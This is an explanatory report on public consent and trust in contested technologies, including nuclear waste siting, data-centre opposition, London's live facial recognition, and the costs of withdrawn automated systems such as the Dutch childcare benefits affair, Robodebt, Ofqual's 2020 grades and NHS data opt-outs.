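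How people reach the decision seems to matter more reliably. Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995), in *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, found that people who might have to live near a Swiss repository cared most about whether the procedure was fair. They disliked auctions and favoured giving authority to the affected community. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, tested a local referendum combined with payments in a randomised choice experiment and concluded that the combination could solve the siting problem. However, people in that experiment were choosing between hypothetical plans. Wolfenschiessen, which had a real vote and real money, did not get a repository because its neighbours could vote too.

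### Is it consent, or rock, jobs and trust?

The right to refuse might have had little to do with the Nordic countries' success. Much of Finland and Sweden, like northern Ontario, lies on old, hard crystalline rock, and a company with many suitable sites can more easily leave a place where residents object. This geology makes it easier to ask for consent, but it doesn't explain the American failure, since the Department of Energy also had several candidate sites until Congress removed them.

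Existing nuclear jobs look like a better explanation. Olkiluoto and Forsmark both had reactors, and people there had lived with the industry for decades, while Storuman and Malå, which had no reactors, said no. This explanation fits Canada less well. Ignace is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest reactor, but 77% of participants in its community vote were in favour. South Bruce, the other finalist, is close to one of the world's largest nuclear power stations, but its referendum passed with only 51.2%.

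Neither of two studies suggests that the Nordic host communities accepted nuclear waste because they were too poor to refuse it. Lehtonen (2015) compared host communities in Finland, Sweden and France and classed only the French one as economically marginal and politically powerless. *Where to put nuclear waste?* (2012) reports that Matti Kojo, Mika Kari and Tapio Litmanen found affluent men in Finland more often in favour of the site than women or disadvantaged people.

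General trust in government is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Finns and Swedes trust their institutions more than Americans do. But the same American department that failed in Nevada has run a repository for waste from the nuclear weapons programme near Carlsbad, New Mexico, since 1999. Local leaders had sought the project when mining declined, and Pacific Standard's *Who Wants the Nuclear Waste?* counts Carlsbad among American towns that are proud of their repositories. Even at Yucca Mountain, the surrounding Nye County told the department in 2012 that it consented. Like Wolfenschiessen, it was willing to host a repository, but the wider region was not.

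Whether "the community consented" therefore depends on which voters are counted, and counting only the people who receive the money will usually produce a yes. Dallenwil's residents had most of the same worries as the host village, but not its share of the money.

Four countries are too few to separate these causes, and nobody assigned them at random. A volunteer process also selects places that were already inclined to agree, so its success doesn't show that asking for consent changes minds. In Nidwalden, Nagra returned with a better offer after losing the 1995 vote. It made the waste retrievable, proposed an exploratory tunnel before any full licence and extended the payments. But Krütli and colleagues surveyed 532 residents in 2007 and found that only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 voted yes in 2002. Many people saw the second vote as an affront to the first. This kind of evidence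 doesn't show that consent is the whole explanation, but because communities could refuse, Nordic companies at least learned early where not to build.

Switzerland later removed the cantons' veto. A 2003 law left the decision to the federal government and, if enough citizens ask for it, a national referendum. Nagra now plans a repository at Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich. Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* reports that 66% of people across the country said they would accept it in a survey the company commissioned, and that acceptance was also high in the affected region. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, on the same survey, adds that 71% supported compensating the region as long as the sum wasn't excessive. A local veto may therefore not be necessary for public acceptance, though the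 people of Nördlich Lägern have yet to face a real decision.

### Data centres

The nearest thing in AI to a waste repository is the data centre, a warehouse of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. Its neighbours put up with noise, construction and new power lines, while its users are elsewhere. American local councils usually control how land is used, so residents who have no say over AI itself can sometimes block a data centre.

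Local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs. For the following three months, Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed. The climate news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

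These sums are the announced price of the buildings, and the loss to society is much smaller. At the 3.5% discount rate that the Home Office used, delaying a project by a year reduces the present value of its net benefits by about 3.4%. A cancelled project may also be built somewhere else, which leaves the country with much the same computing capacity and moves the noise to a different town. Adding up the full price of blocked and delayed projects makes opposition look far more expensive than it is.

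It is also unclear how much of the opposition is about AI. The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that electricity is a more serious problem than water, which has become the symbol of these disputes although many newer data centres recycle their cooling water. Residents want to know whether the developer or household customers will pay for new substations and power lines. These are ordinary complaints about large industrial sites, and some would apply to a steelworks too.

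But the newsletter puts opposition at close to 70%, including people with no project nearby, who are unlikely to be objecting to noise. It suggests that environmental objections often express a deeper concern about power and consent. That is an interpretation, and the newsletter cites no survey that separates the motives. Some of the deeper concern may also be about how corporations have acted in the past rather than about AI. In Wisconsin, residents remember that the electronics company Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs and created about 1,000.

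Offers of money raise the same difficulty with data centres as they did in Switzerland. Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes for 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, or about $700 for each of the village's roughly 28,000 residents. Gradient Flow accepts that such sums can transform local services but says that a larger offer can look like an attempt to buy consent. In one small township, officials voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it couldn't afford to keep fighting. The settlement may have included money for schools, but it also showed residents that a company could overturn their officials' vote.

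Concern about electricity bills is hard to separate from distrust of the developer, because residents who don't believe the developer will expect to pay for the power lines whatever it promises. A study could test which matters more by giving some towns a legally binding guarantee that the project won't raise household rates, and others only the usual assurance. If opposition fell only where the guarantee was binding, residents had been worried about their bills and had doubted the promise. If opposition stayed high in both groups, residents probably objected to the company or to AI.

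## How was public trust weighed when British police adopted live facial recognition?

London boroughs could not refuse live facial recognition the way voters in Storuman could refuse nuclear waste. Newham's council passed a motion against the cameras in January 2023, but the Metropolitan Police had since used them there 31 times, according to Zoë Garbett's *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, and she wants the force to stop using the cameras. The force decides where to deploy them, although it works under the doctrine of policing by consent. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that the Mayor set up to advise on matters affecting public confidence, came closest to setting a public test for those decisions.

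### The panel's first condition

By May 2019 the Metropolitan Police had run ten trials of live facial recognition. The London Policing Ethics Panel reviewed them and set five conditions for any further use, listed in the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019). The first is that the gain in public safety must outweigh any potential public distrust of the technology. The others require evidence that the cameras won't bring racial or gender bias into policing, authorisation of each deployment as necessary and proportionate, training for operators, and strict guidelines.

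The panel also surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners. About 57% found police use of facial recognition acceptable, rising to about 83% for searches for serious offenders. Half thought it would make them feel safer, while more than a third worried about privacy. Garbett adds that younger people and Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity Londoners were much more likely to say they would stay away from events with the cameras. The panel concluded that the ethical problems were important but were not reasons to reject the technology altogether.

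The first condition is a cost-benefit test that counts distrust as a cost. It gives no unit for safety or distrust, sets no threshold, and doesn't specify who should weigh them. It also refers to distrust in the technology, although the panel's chair, Suzanne Shale, said the aim was to protect the relationship between the police and the public. Trust in the technology differs from trust in the police. In the 2026 poll in Policing Insight, far more people were comfortable with the technology than trusted the police to use it.

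Outsiders can check something about each of the other four conditions. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for bias, senior officers authorise each deployment, the force says its operators are trained, and it has published its policy. They would find it much harder to learn whether anyone tested the first condition. In December 2025 the Mayor said that the panel had recently assessed the force against five ethical conditions, and that its recommendations now guided his oversight. His answer, which Garbett quotes, doesn't explain how the panel weighed safety against distrust.

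Garbett also asked the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, to act on her findings. City Hall published the reply, from April 2026, alongside Garbett's *Zoë Garbett AM live facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Comer-Schwartz called preventing crime while maintaining public confidence "a delicate balance". She was satisfied with the force's documents, internal governance and controls, but gave no estimate of how the cameras had affected public confidence. She also wrote that the software does produce statistically significant bias at the setting the police use, but she probably left out a "not", since she meant to reassure Garbett and the police describe the same tests as showing balanced results.

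A panel that has seen evidence in private may have good reason to think the condition is met. But the published safeguards mostly apply to one deployment at a time, and the number of deployments has grown quickly. Garbett counts three in 2020, none in 2021, six in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. A superintendent who approves one afternoon's operation may reasonably expect it to reduce public goodwill only slightly. If nobody reviews the total, 231 such decisions could add up to a loss that no officer had to consider.

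### Support that depends on trust

A London study by Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues, *Live facial recognition* (2020), found that trust in the police and belief in their legitimacy were important predictors of whether people accepted the cameras. Legitimacy in particular seemed to ease people's worries about privacy. Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford later wrote that people accepted the technology if they generally trusted the police to do the right thing.

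The Home Office found the same pattern in its January 2025 survey.

| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

If support depends on trust, a poll showing high support partly measures the goodwill that the police already had. Such a poll is also a poor way to detect a loss of trust. Suppose that a tenth of the population moved from trusting the police "somewhat" to "not very much", and that their support for facial recognition fell from the first group's 72% to the second group's 46%. Overall support would fall by a tenth of that gap, or 2.6 points, from 64% to a little over 61%. Many pollsters would put that change down to chance, even though the police had suffered a serious loss of trust.

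Neither study followed the same people over time, so trust in the police may not be what causes support for the cameras. Some people may like both simply because they are comfortable with authority. The ethics panel's condition also concerns the cameras' effect on trust, which a single survey can't establish.

### Arrests and false alerts

There are plenty of figures for the safety side of the panel's test, but they are easy to confuse because some cover a single year and others are running totals.

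| Arrests | Period covered | When published |
|---|---|---|
| 962 | September 2024 to September 2025 | October 2025 |
| More than 1,400 | Running total | October 2025 |
| 1,130 | Calendar year 2025 | February 2026 |
| 1,700 | Running total | January 2026 |
| More than 2,100 | Since the start of 2024 | April 2026 |
| About 2,500 | Since the start of 2024 | May 2026 |

The first two figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). They are often confused. For example, Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* attributes the 1,400 arrests to a single year. Garbett supplied the 1,130 figure, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, gave the 1,700, according to a University of Reading research blog. The last two figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial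 review over use of Live Facial Recognition* and Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

Most of these figures are consistent. At about 1,100 arrests a year, the total would rise from 1,400 in the autumn to 1,700 by January. But the rise from 2,100 in late April to 2,500 a month later would require several times the usual number of arrests, so the April figure was probably already out of date when the force announced it.

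The number of arrests is also a poor measure of benefit. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls, but theft and similar offences were the most common reason for arrest. One man had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman, and it is fair to assume that he would not have been caught without the cameras. Garbett, however, points to a 36-year-old woman who was arrested for missing a court date over an assault in 2004, when she was probably 15. Some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway, and the totals don't show how many.

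The force reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, from more than three million faces scanned, or 0.0003%. After the court case it gave 12 for "last year", which is probably the count for the calendar year. Officers did not stop four of the ten people in the first count and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force says no false alert has led to an arrest.

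But a false alert means only that the system picked out the wrong person. Garbett reports that in 2025 officers stopped another 925 people without taking further action, nearly as many as they arrested and 45% of the 2,055 people stopped in total. If there were only a dozen false alerts, few of the 925 can have been misidentified. Most were probably on the watchlist for some reason other than an arrest warrant. In May 2026, Reuters watched officers in Victoria question one man and let him go. The force later explained that the alert related to court restrictions on him. The police would count that alert as correct, but the man and anyone who saw the stop may still have come to think less of the police.

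Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force's reply that this was a very small sample and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. By a standard calculation, eight out of ten is compatible with a true share of about 44% to 97%, so chance is a plausible explanation only if Black people made up about 44% or more of those the cameras scanned. That is far above their share of London's population, but the share scanned may have been high because the force often works in areas with large Black populations. The make-up of the watchlist matters too. The force's claim could be right, but the small sample is not enough to establish it.

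Garbett also found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards where the white share of the population was below the London average. She takes this as evidence of bias in where police send the cameras. The force chooses most sites because they are crime hotspots, so the pattern might instead reflect where recorded crime is high. The reason may matter less for public trust than the result, which is that the people scanned most often are more likely to belong to the groups that most doubt the police.

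### The cost nobody added up

Safety benefits also have to be weighed against the money and police time used to produce them. Garbett repeatedly asked the Mayor for the full cost. He answered that the force uses the cameras to support wider operations, so "specific costs are not collated". There was no business case either, probably because the spending did not count as new investment. The only official figure she found was a 2023 estimate of £500,000 for hardware and software.

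Staff time is probably the larger cost, but the force has refused to say how many officers attend a deployment, on the grounds that numbers change during an operation. The force reported one arrest for every 35 minutes that the cameras ran in the Croydon pilot. Each arrest would have taken about six officer-hours with ten officers on duty, or more than 17 with thirty. Even 17 hours might be good value compared with sending detectives to search for a suspect. But without the number of officers, an outsider can't tell whether the cameras save police time, as the commissioner says they do.

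So neither side of the panel's test is complete. Distrust has no figure at all, and the benefit has only a gross one.

### What the High Court decided

Shaun Thompson, one of the people wrongly flagged, took the force to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Thompson, a Black man who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by street violence, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Garbett writes that they let him go after 30 minutes, once he had shown them a photograph of his passport.

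They argued that the force's September 2024 policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition, and so breached the rights to private life, free expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. They did not argue that the technology is unlawful in itself. A public body may interfere with these Convention rights only under rules that are accessible, have foreseeable effects and protect against arbitrary decisions.

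A similar challenge had partly succeeded in 2020. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), the Court of Appeal accepted that a legal framework for the cameras existed, but found that South Wales Police had broken privacy, data protection and equality law in two pilots. One reason was that the force's rules did not make clear who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used.

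On 21 April 2026 the High Court held that the London policy had corrected those faults. The policy allows deployments in only three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also requires a senior officer to consider whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from lawful protest. The judges thought this was very different from a single officer acting on a hunch, and dismissed the claim.

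The judgment does not show that the panel's first condition has been met, because the court did not have to weigh arrests against lost trust. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. The claimants did not ask them to decide whether the policy was proportionate, or whether the force had complied with its statutory duty to consider equality. The court also refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness, because they did not help answer the legal question.

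After the ruling, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the question was no longer whether to use the technology but "why we would choose not to". One good reason was that the policy might be unlawful, and the ruling removes it. But on Beetham's account, conformity to rules is only the first of three requirements for legitimacy. A judge can decide whether the policy meets that requirement, subject to any appeal, but not whether the public shares the beliefs behind the rules or consents to them.

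### What people accept, and where

The Home Office's survey is the best evidence of what the public believes, because it sampled people at random and asked about specific uses. Among respondents, 59% thought it always or usually acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find criminal suspects, 29% thought it sometimes acceptable and 8% thought it never acceptable. Even among those who answered "never", 54% accepted it for murder when the survey named the offence.

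Acceptance depended heavily on location. 81% approved of the cameras at airports, 61% in shopping centres and high streets, and 37% on residential streets. 79% thought them always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% in low-crime areas. A resident who tells a pollster she supports the cameras may be picturing an airport, and might object to one outside her flat.

The survey also asked what people would do if they knew police were using the cameras in a public area. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, 17% might avoid the area or spend less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say that they would or might stay away. These are only intentions, and people who need to catch a train will probably walk past the cameras regardless of what they told the Home Office. But the answers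 do point to a gap in the police figures, because the 470,000 people who passed the Croydon cameras do not include anyone who took another route.

Surveys seldom show why people hold the views they do, but the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* gives some idea, from three discussions with 36 Londoners in June 2026. Most wanted the police to use more technology and were comfortable with ordinary CCTV and number-plate cameras, but live facial recognition caused the most debate. Some said that people with nothing to hide had nothing to fear, while others thought of their face as part of their identity and did not want it used without good reason. People in one group did not fully understand that the system keeps no scans of passers-by who match nobody on the watchlist, so a better explanation might remove part of their worry.

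The discussions also suggest how the cameras could increase trust. Several people described phone thefts and shoplifting that the police did nothing about, and one no longer saw any point in reporting a stolen phone. If they saw wanted people being arrested on their high street, they might think better of the police and report more crime. One group wanted to hear about the cameras' successes through real cases, because they did not trust statistics alone. But a smaller number of people objected to the police as an institution, which one called "still institutionally racist", and more arrests would not resolve that objection. The younger people in one group were wary even of officers on foot, whom older people found reassuring.

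Thirty-six people can't represent London, and the foundation did not count how many held each view. Still, it noticed that support narrowed when people talked about specific places, long storage of data, or systems spreading beyond their original purpose. The force's use of the cameras has been spreading in this way. It began with vans and moved on to fixed cameras in Croydon, where Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon* quoted local councillors complaining that the force had not engaged with the community. In November 2025 Rowley told the London Assembly that he would be nervous about the effect of using the cameras at protests, though he did not rule it out. Six months later the force used them on the approaches to an anti-immigration march, citing intelligence about a threat to public safety.

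In November 2026, 100 officers began a trial of handheld facial recognition, in which an officer photographs a person in the street and checks the picture against a police database (Big Brother Watch, 2026). In the Home Office's survey, this was the least accepted kind of police facial recognition. Half of respondents thought it always or usually acceptable, 11% thought it never acceptable, and a third had not heard of it. Polls about other kinds of facial recognition are therefore weak evidence that the public consents to this one.

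### Who judges what is acceptable?

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of live facial recognition. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a new law, and ministers wrote in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* that the public seemed to support police use if it came with the necessary safeguards. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, they announced that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50, enough for every force in England and Wales to have access, and pledged £11.6 million for live facial recognition.

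The government published its decision on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). It intends to pass a statute giving police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. One independent watchdog would take over the work of the existing oversight bodies, with power to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Officials had considered the national survey and the consultation replies. They had also sought out people from under-represented groups, who are less likely to answer a formal consultation, and published the findings as a public dialogue. This was sensible, because a national average is dominated by people who already trust the police.

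William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plan. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also listed several things the plan left open, including who would determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each use. The ethics panel had left much the same question open seven years earlier. The bill has yet to come before Parliament, so ministers still have time to answer the question.

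The result would probably depend on who weighed the loss of public trust. A police force sees the arrests most clearly but has an interest in keeping its tools. A national watchdog would be more independent, but if it relied on national polls it would find a majority in favour almost everywhere. Borough councils are closer to the people the cameras scan. The London Assembly's *Mayor should gauge London Boroughs' support for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) records a July vote that backed the technology and asked the Mayor and the commissioner to write to every borough to find out whether it supported deployments in its area. The motion did not propose that a council's refusal should bind the police. Councils can also be unreliable guides to public trust. Comer-Schwartz voted for Islington's motion against the cameras as council leader in 2024, and now helps to oversee a force that uses them.

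### Has trust gone up or down?

In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police said that its live facial recognition cameras were helping to "drive trust", citing as evidence that 74% of Londoners now trusted the force. It gave no earlier figure for comparison and no separate figure for areas with the cameras. Even a clear rise in trust could have come from falling crime, better officers or fading memories of past scandals. Trust could also have risen even if the cameras lowered it, provided something else raised it more.

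Polls on the technology itself seem to show growing support since 2019, but each pollster asked about something slightly different.

| When | Who answered | Subject of the question | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 1,000 Londoners | Whether police use is acceptable | 57% |
| 2019 | The same Londoners | Use to search for serious offenders | About 83% |
| January 2025 | 3,920 adults in England and Wales | Support for police use in general | 64% |
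| Published October 2025 | Londoners | Live cameras to keep people safe | 85% |
| January 2026 | 1,001 people in England and Wales | Comfort with searches for people on watchlists | Almost 80% |
| Published April 2026 | Londoners | Live cameras to help keep people safe | About 80% |

The two rows for 2019 show how much the wording matters, because the same people were 26 points more favourable when the question mentioned serious offenders. The rise from 57% to 80% may only reflect the difference between a question about police use and one about safety. If the two police figures for London are comparable, support fell by about five points in the six months when the force was expanding its use of the cameras. The force didn't publish the sample size or exact wording for either figure, so the fall could easily be due to rounding or chance.

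The evidence on differences between groups is firmer, but it covers levels of support, not changes in support. In the Home Office's survey, older and white people were more likely to support police use, while Black people, younger people and people with degrees were more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely than others to say that police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects. This does not show that the cameras lowered any group's trust in the police, since many of the doubters already distrusted the police before the cameras were introduced.

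The evidence lacks a measure of trust in the police before and after the cameras arrived, both in places that got them and in similar places that did not. If trust fell by six points in the places with cameras and by two in the others, the cameras would be the likely cause of the four-point difference. Researchers would need to report the results separately for each ethnic and age group. They would also need some record of what people did, such as how many reported minor crimes, were willing to give witness statements, or used the high street.

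Such a study would be large but not impractical. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, each of the four samples (camera areas and comparison areas, before and after) needs about

n = 4 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the share who trust the police at the start and 7.84 is the standard multiplier for a test at the 5% level. With p at 0.74 and *d* at five points, n comes to about 2,400, or some 9,600 interviews in all. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the number, and a separate answer for Black Londoners would need thousands more interviews with them. The force already quotes quarterly surveys of Londoners, so part of the data may exist.

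It would be best to start measuring public trust before the cameras arrive. London's police force plans to have fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The 40 new vans offer a better chance to compare forces with and without the technology, because the government could choose at random which forces receive them first. Once every force has used the vans for a year or two, few places will be left for comparison.

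## What did it cost when AI systems lost public acceptance?

British police have kept their cameras, but other public bodies have had to give up automated systems after the public, a court or a parliament turned against them. Their accounts tend to combine three costs worth separating. Compensation goes to people the system treated wrongly. Withdrawal costs include shutting the system down, checking its old decisions, holding inquiries and losing whatever it did well. Lost trust does harm when people change their behaviour, including many whose cases the system never handled.

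If a welfare agency wrongly demands A$3,000 from a woman and later pays her damages, the damages are compensation, and the staff hours spent on her file are a cost of withdrawal. If her neighbour hears about it and decides not to claim benefits when he loses his job, that is harm from lost trust, and the agency will have no record of it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes the model as self-learning, which makes it machine learning, and reports that it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. But much of the harm came from the rules and from the officials who demanded money back after the model flagged a claim. Under the tax office's strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her own small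 share of the fees could lose a whole year's benefit. A parliamentary inquiry found that the agency had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The system was meant to save money by preventing fraud. By the end of 2025, the government had spent about €6.9 billion on repair, and it expects to need no more than €11.6 billion in all, according to its answers to members of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). It had recognised 43,753 victims, so it had spent an average of about €158,000 for each. The inquiry had put the number of wrongly accused families at about 26,000.

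Basic compensation accounts for just over €1.7 billion, a quarter of the total. Victims who went through a full assessment received about €40,400 on average. Another €0.8 billion or so went to their children, at about €7,000 each. The government also paid off private debts and ran an organisation to handle the claims, which had 2,320 full-time staff at the start of 2025. Of the €4.3 billion still in the budget, €1.1 billion is for running the schemes.

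Repair was expensive partly because the government made new mistakes. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents, about a third of all victims, whom a full assessment later recognised. Courts set the agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them. Families who already distrusted the tax office had to go back to the state and wait.

The government gave no figure for lost trust in its answers. One member asked how people who might distrust the state could feel comfortable using a new online route for claiming further damages. The state secretary replied that the ministry had chosen staff partly for how well they suited a recovery operation, and that parents could ask for help from someone with experience of the affair. The money spent on these measures is a cost of lost trust, but the accounts include it in the cost of running the schemes. Another member asked how many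 people had received enough help to get on with their lives, and the state secretary said there was no quantitative answer.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule and no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and honestly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. The rule assumed she had earned A$500 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$6,500. She received a debt notice and had to prove it wrong.

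The Australian news agency AAP reported that the Robodebt scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million. It cost A$971 million to run and wind back, so it lost A$565 million before any compensation. The government had wrongly taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records about A$112 million in compensation paid in 2022 and A$475 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, about A$587 million in total. The new settlement also provides up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The litigation funder wanted A$71.25 million of the A$475 million as its commission, according to a notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025). That would leave an average of about A$3,200 for each of the roughly 125,000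 people who registered. The first payments were due from October 2026, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nine years after the scheme ended.

The New Daily (2026) put Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme's own costs and the two settlements come to only about A$1.6 billion, so the total must also include most or all of the A$751 million that the government refunded, which The Conversation lists separately. The refunds returned money that people had never owed, so they were not a new loss to the country, although going without the money for years did real harm. Even the A$1.6 billion may include the first settlement twice, because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dealt with the costs of settling in the same chapter as the costs of administration, expert help and inquiries.

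These are all sums the government spent. Evidence of how claimants changed their behaviour afterwards is harder to find. The number who registered for the second settlement is about a third of the number who had money wrongly taken. Some of those who didn't register may have wanted nothing more to do with the agency, while others may have been ineligible, moved house or thought the likely payment too small. A cheap survey of them could have distinguished these reasons.

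### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, ministers cancelled exams in England, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades with a statistical formula, not machine learning. The promised benefit was fairness between years rather than savings. For larger classes, the formula distributed the school's past grades among that year's pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. An outstanding pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore receive a lower grade than her work deserved. About 39% of A-level grades were below the teachers' estimates, and after four days of protest ministers let pupils have the teachers' grades where those were higher.

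When the formula was withdrawn, pupils got better grades instead of compensation. Top grades rose from about a quarter the year before to well over a third, so results lost the comparability with earlier years that Ofqual had wanted, and universities had to find room for applicants they had already rejected. Distrust also spread to other projects, as one would expect from the experiments on algorithmic transference. Parker reported that officials shelved other uses of AI in education, though the formula was hardly AI. Whether this was a loss depends on how good the shelved projects were, and nobody seems to have estimated their value.

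### The patients who opted out

In May 2021 the health service announced a plan to collect the records held by family doctors (GPs) in one national database for planning and research. People had until 23 June to opt out. The plan involved no AI system. The health service postponed it in June. In July, according to Computer Weekly, the health service said it would not start collecting the records until it had met three conditions.

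Patients in England can register a national data opt-out, which stops the health service from using their confidential records for purposes beyond their own care, such as research. This is the only case in which an official body counted the people who withdrew.

| Date | National opt-outs | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1.23 million | 2.2% |
| 1 June 2021 | 1.76 million | 2.9% |
| 1 July 2021 | 3.03 million | 5.0% |
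| October 2023 | Just over 3.3 million | 5.4% |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million | 5.6% |

*National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (use MY data, 2021) shows that the three million opt-outs in Parker's account are a running total. About 1.28 million people opted out in June 2021, and the rest had done so earlier. *NHS national data opt-outs*, a study of the same weeks, gives 1.34 million. The increase was largest among people aged 40 to 49, whose opt-out rate more than doubled to 6%.

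The totals also suggest that people who opted out did not opt back in. Hutchings's *Questions of trust* (2023) described the opt-out rate as largely stable since the summer of 2021, and it has crept up since. This may reflect inertia more than lasting distrust, because a person who has stopped worrying still has to fill in a form to opt back in. Some evidence from 2018 weighs against that explanation. Officials wrote to everyone who had already opted out and, according to medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026), asked them to return, but the total kept rising month after month. MedConfidential campaigns for the right to opt out, but its figures come from official statistics.

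Opt-outs record lost consent, but they are an imperfect measure of distrust. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey in which 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out. Those who said they had opted out were also more confident than average in the health service's protections. But these self-reports are unreliable. In polls, about 20% of people think they have opted out, several times the true share. In this survey, women reported fewer opt-outs than men, although the official count includes more women than men. Many of the comfortable respondents who reported opting out have probably never done so.

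Patients would have needed a separate opt-out, registered with their GP's practice, to keep their GP records out of the new database. The share of patients with this opt-out rose only by about a quarter, from 2.6% to 3.3%, because the health service had drawn attention to the national opt-out instead. Many people who wanted to protect their GP records had therefore signed up for the national opt-out, which would not have kept those records out of the database.

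### What did the opt-outs cost?

Researchers worry about having less data and about distorted results. The study of the June 2021 opt-outs warned that they could unpredictably distort estimates of how common a disease is, or what it goes with. MedConfidential replies that this damage is always hypothetical, and that England's cancer registry predicted catastrophe and survived. A short formula gives some idea of who is right. If a share q of patients has opted out, then

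true rate − measured rate = q × (rate among those who opted out − rate among the rest)

Suppose 5.6% of patients have opted out, and 20% of them have a disease, compared with 10% of the remaining patients. The true rate is about 10.6%, but a researcher would report 10%. That error is small for most purposes, and a difference as large as two to one is unlikely for most diseases. The error could matter for a rare condition, or in an area where many more people have opted out. Sources disagree about who is missing. Hutchings found opt-outs about a third more common in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived, while medConfidential describes the rate as broadly flat.

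The 2021 opt-outs have probably done modest harm to research so far. The larger loss was the database the health service had planned for the whole country. Nobody counted its value as a loss from the opt-outs, though the plan might have produced less than its supporters hoped.

### The dispute over the NHS data platform

In 2023 NHS England, which runs England's health service, gave the American software company Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. The contract is for the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital records and includes AI tools. Critics object to the views of Palantir's founders and to the risk of depending on one supplier.

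The benefits of the NHS's Palantir platform are disputed. In June 2026 a minister wrote that the platform had helped more than 100,000 additional patients have procedures since March 2024 (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). Health service figures showed that a hospital tool had cut delays by up to 28%, in contrast to findings of "no improvement" (Koopman, 2026). In July NHS England admitted that its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026).

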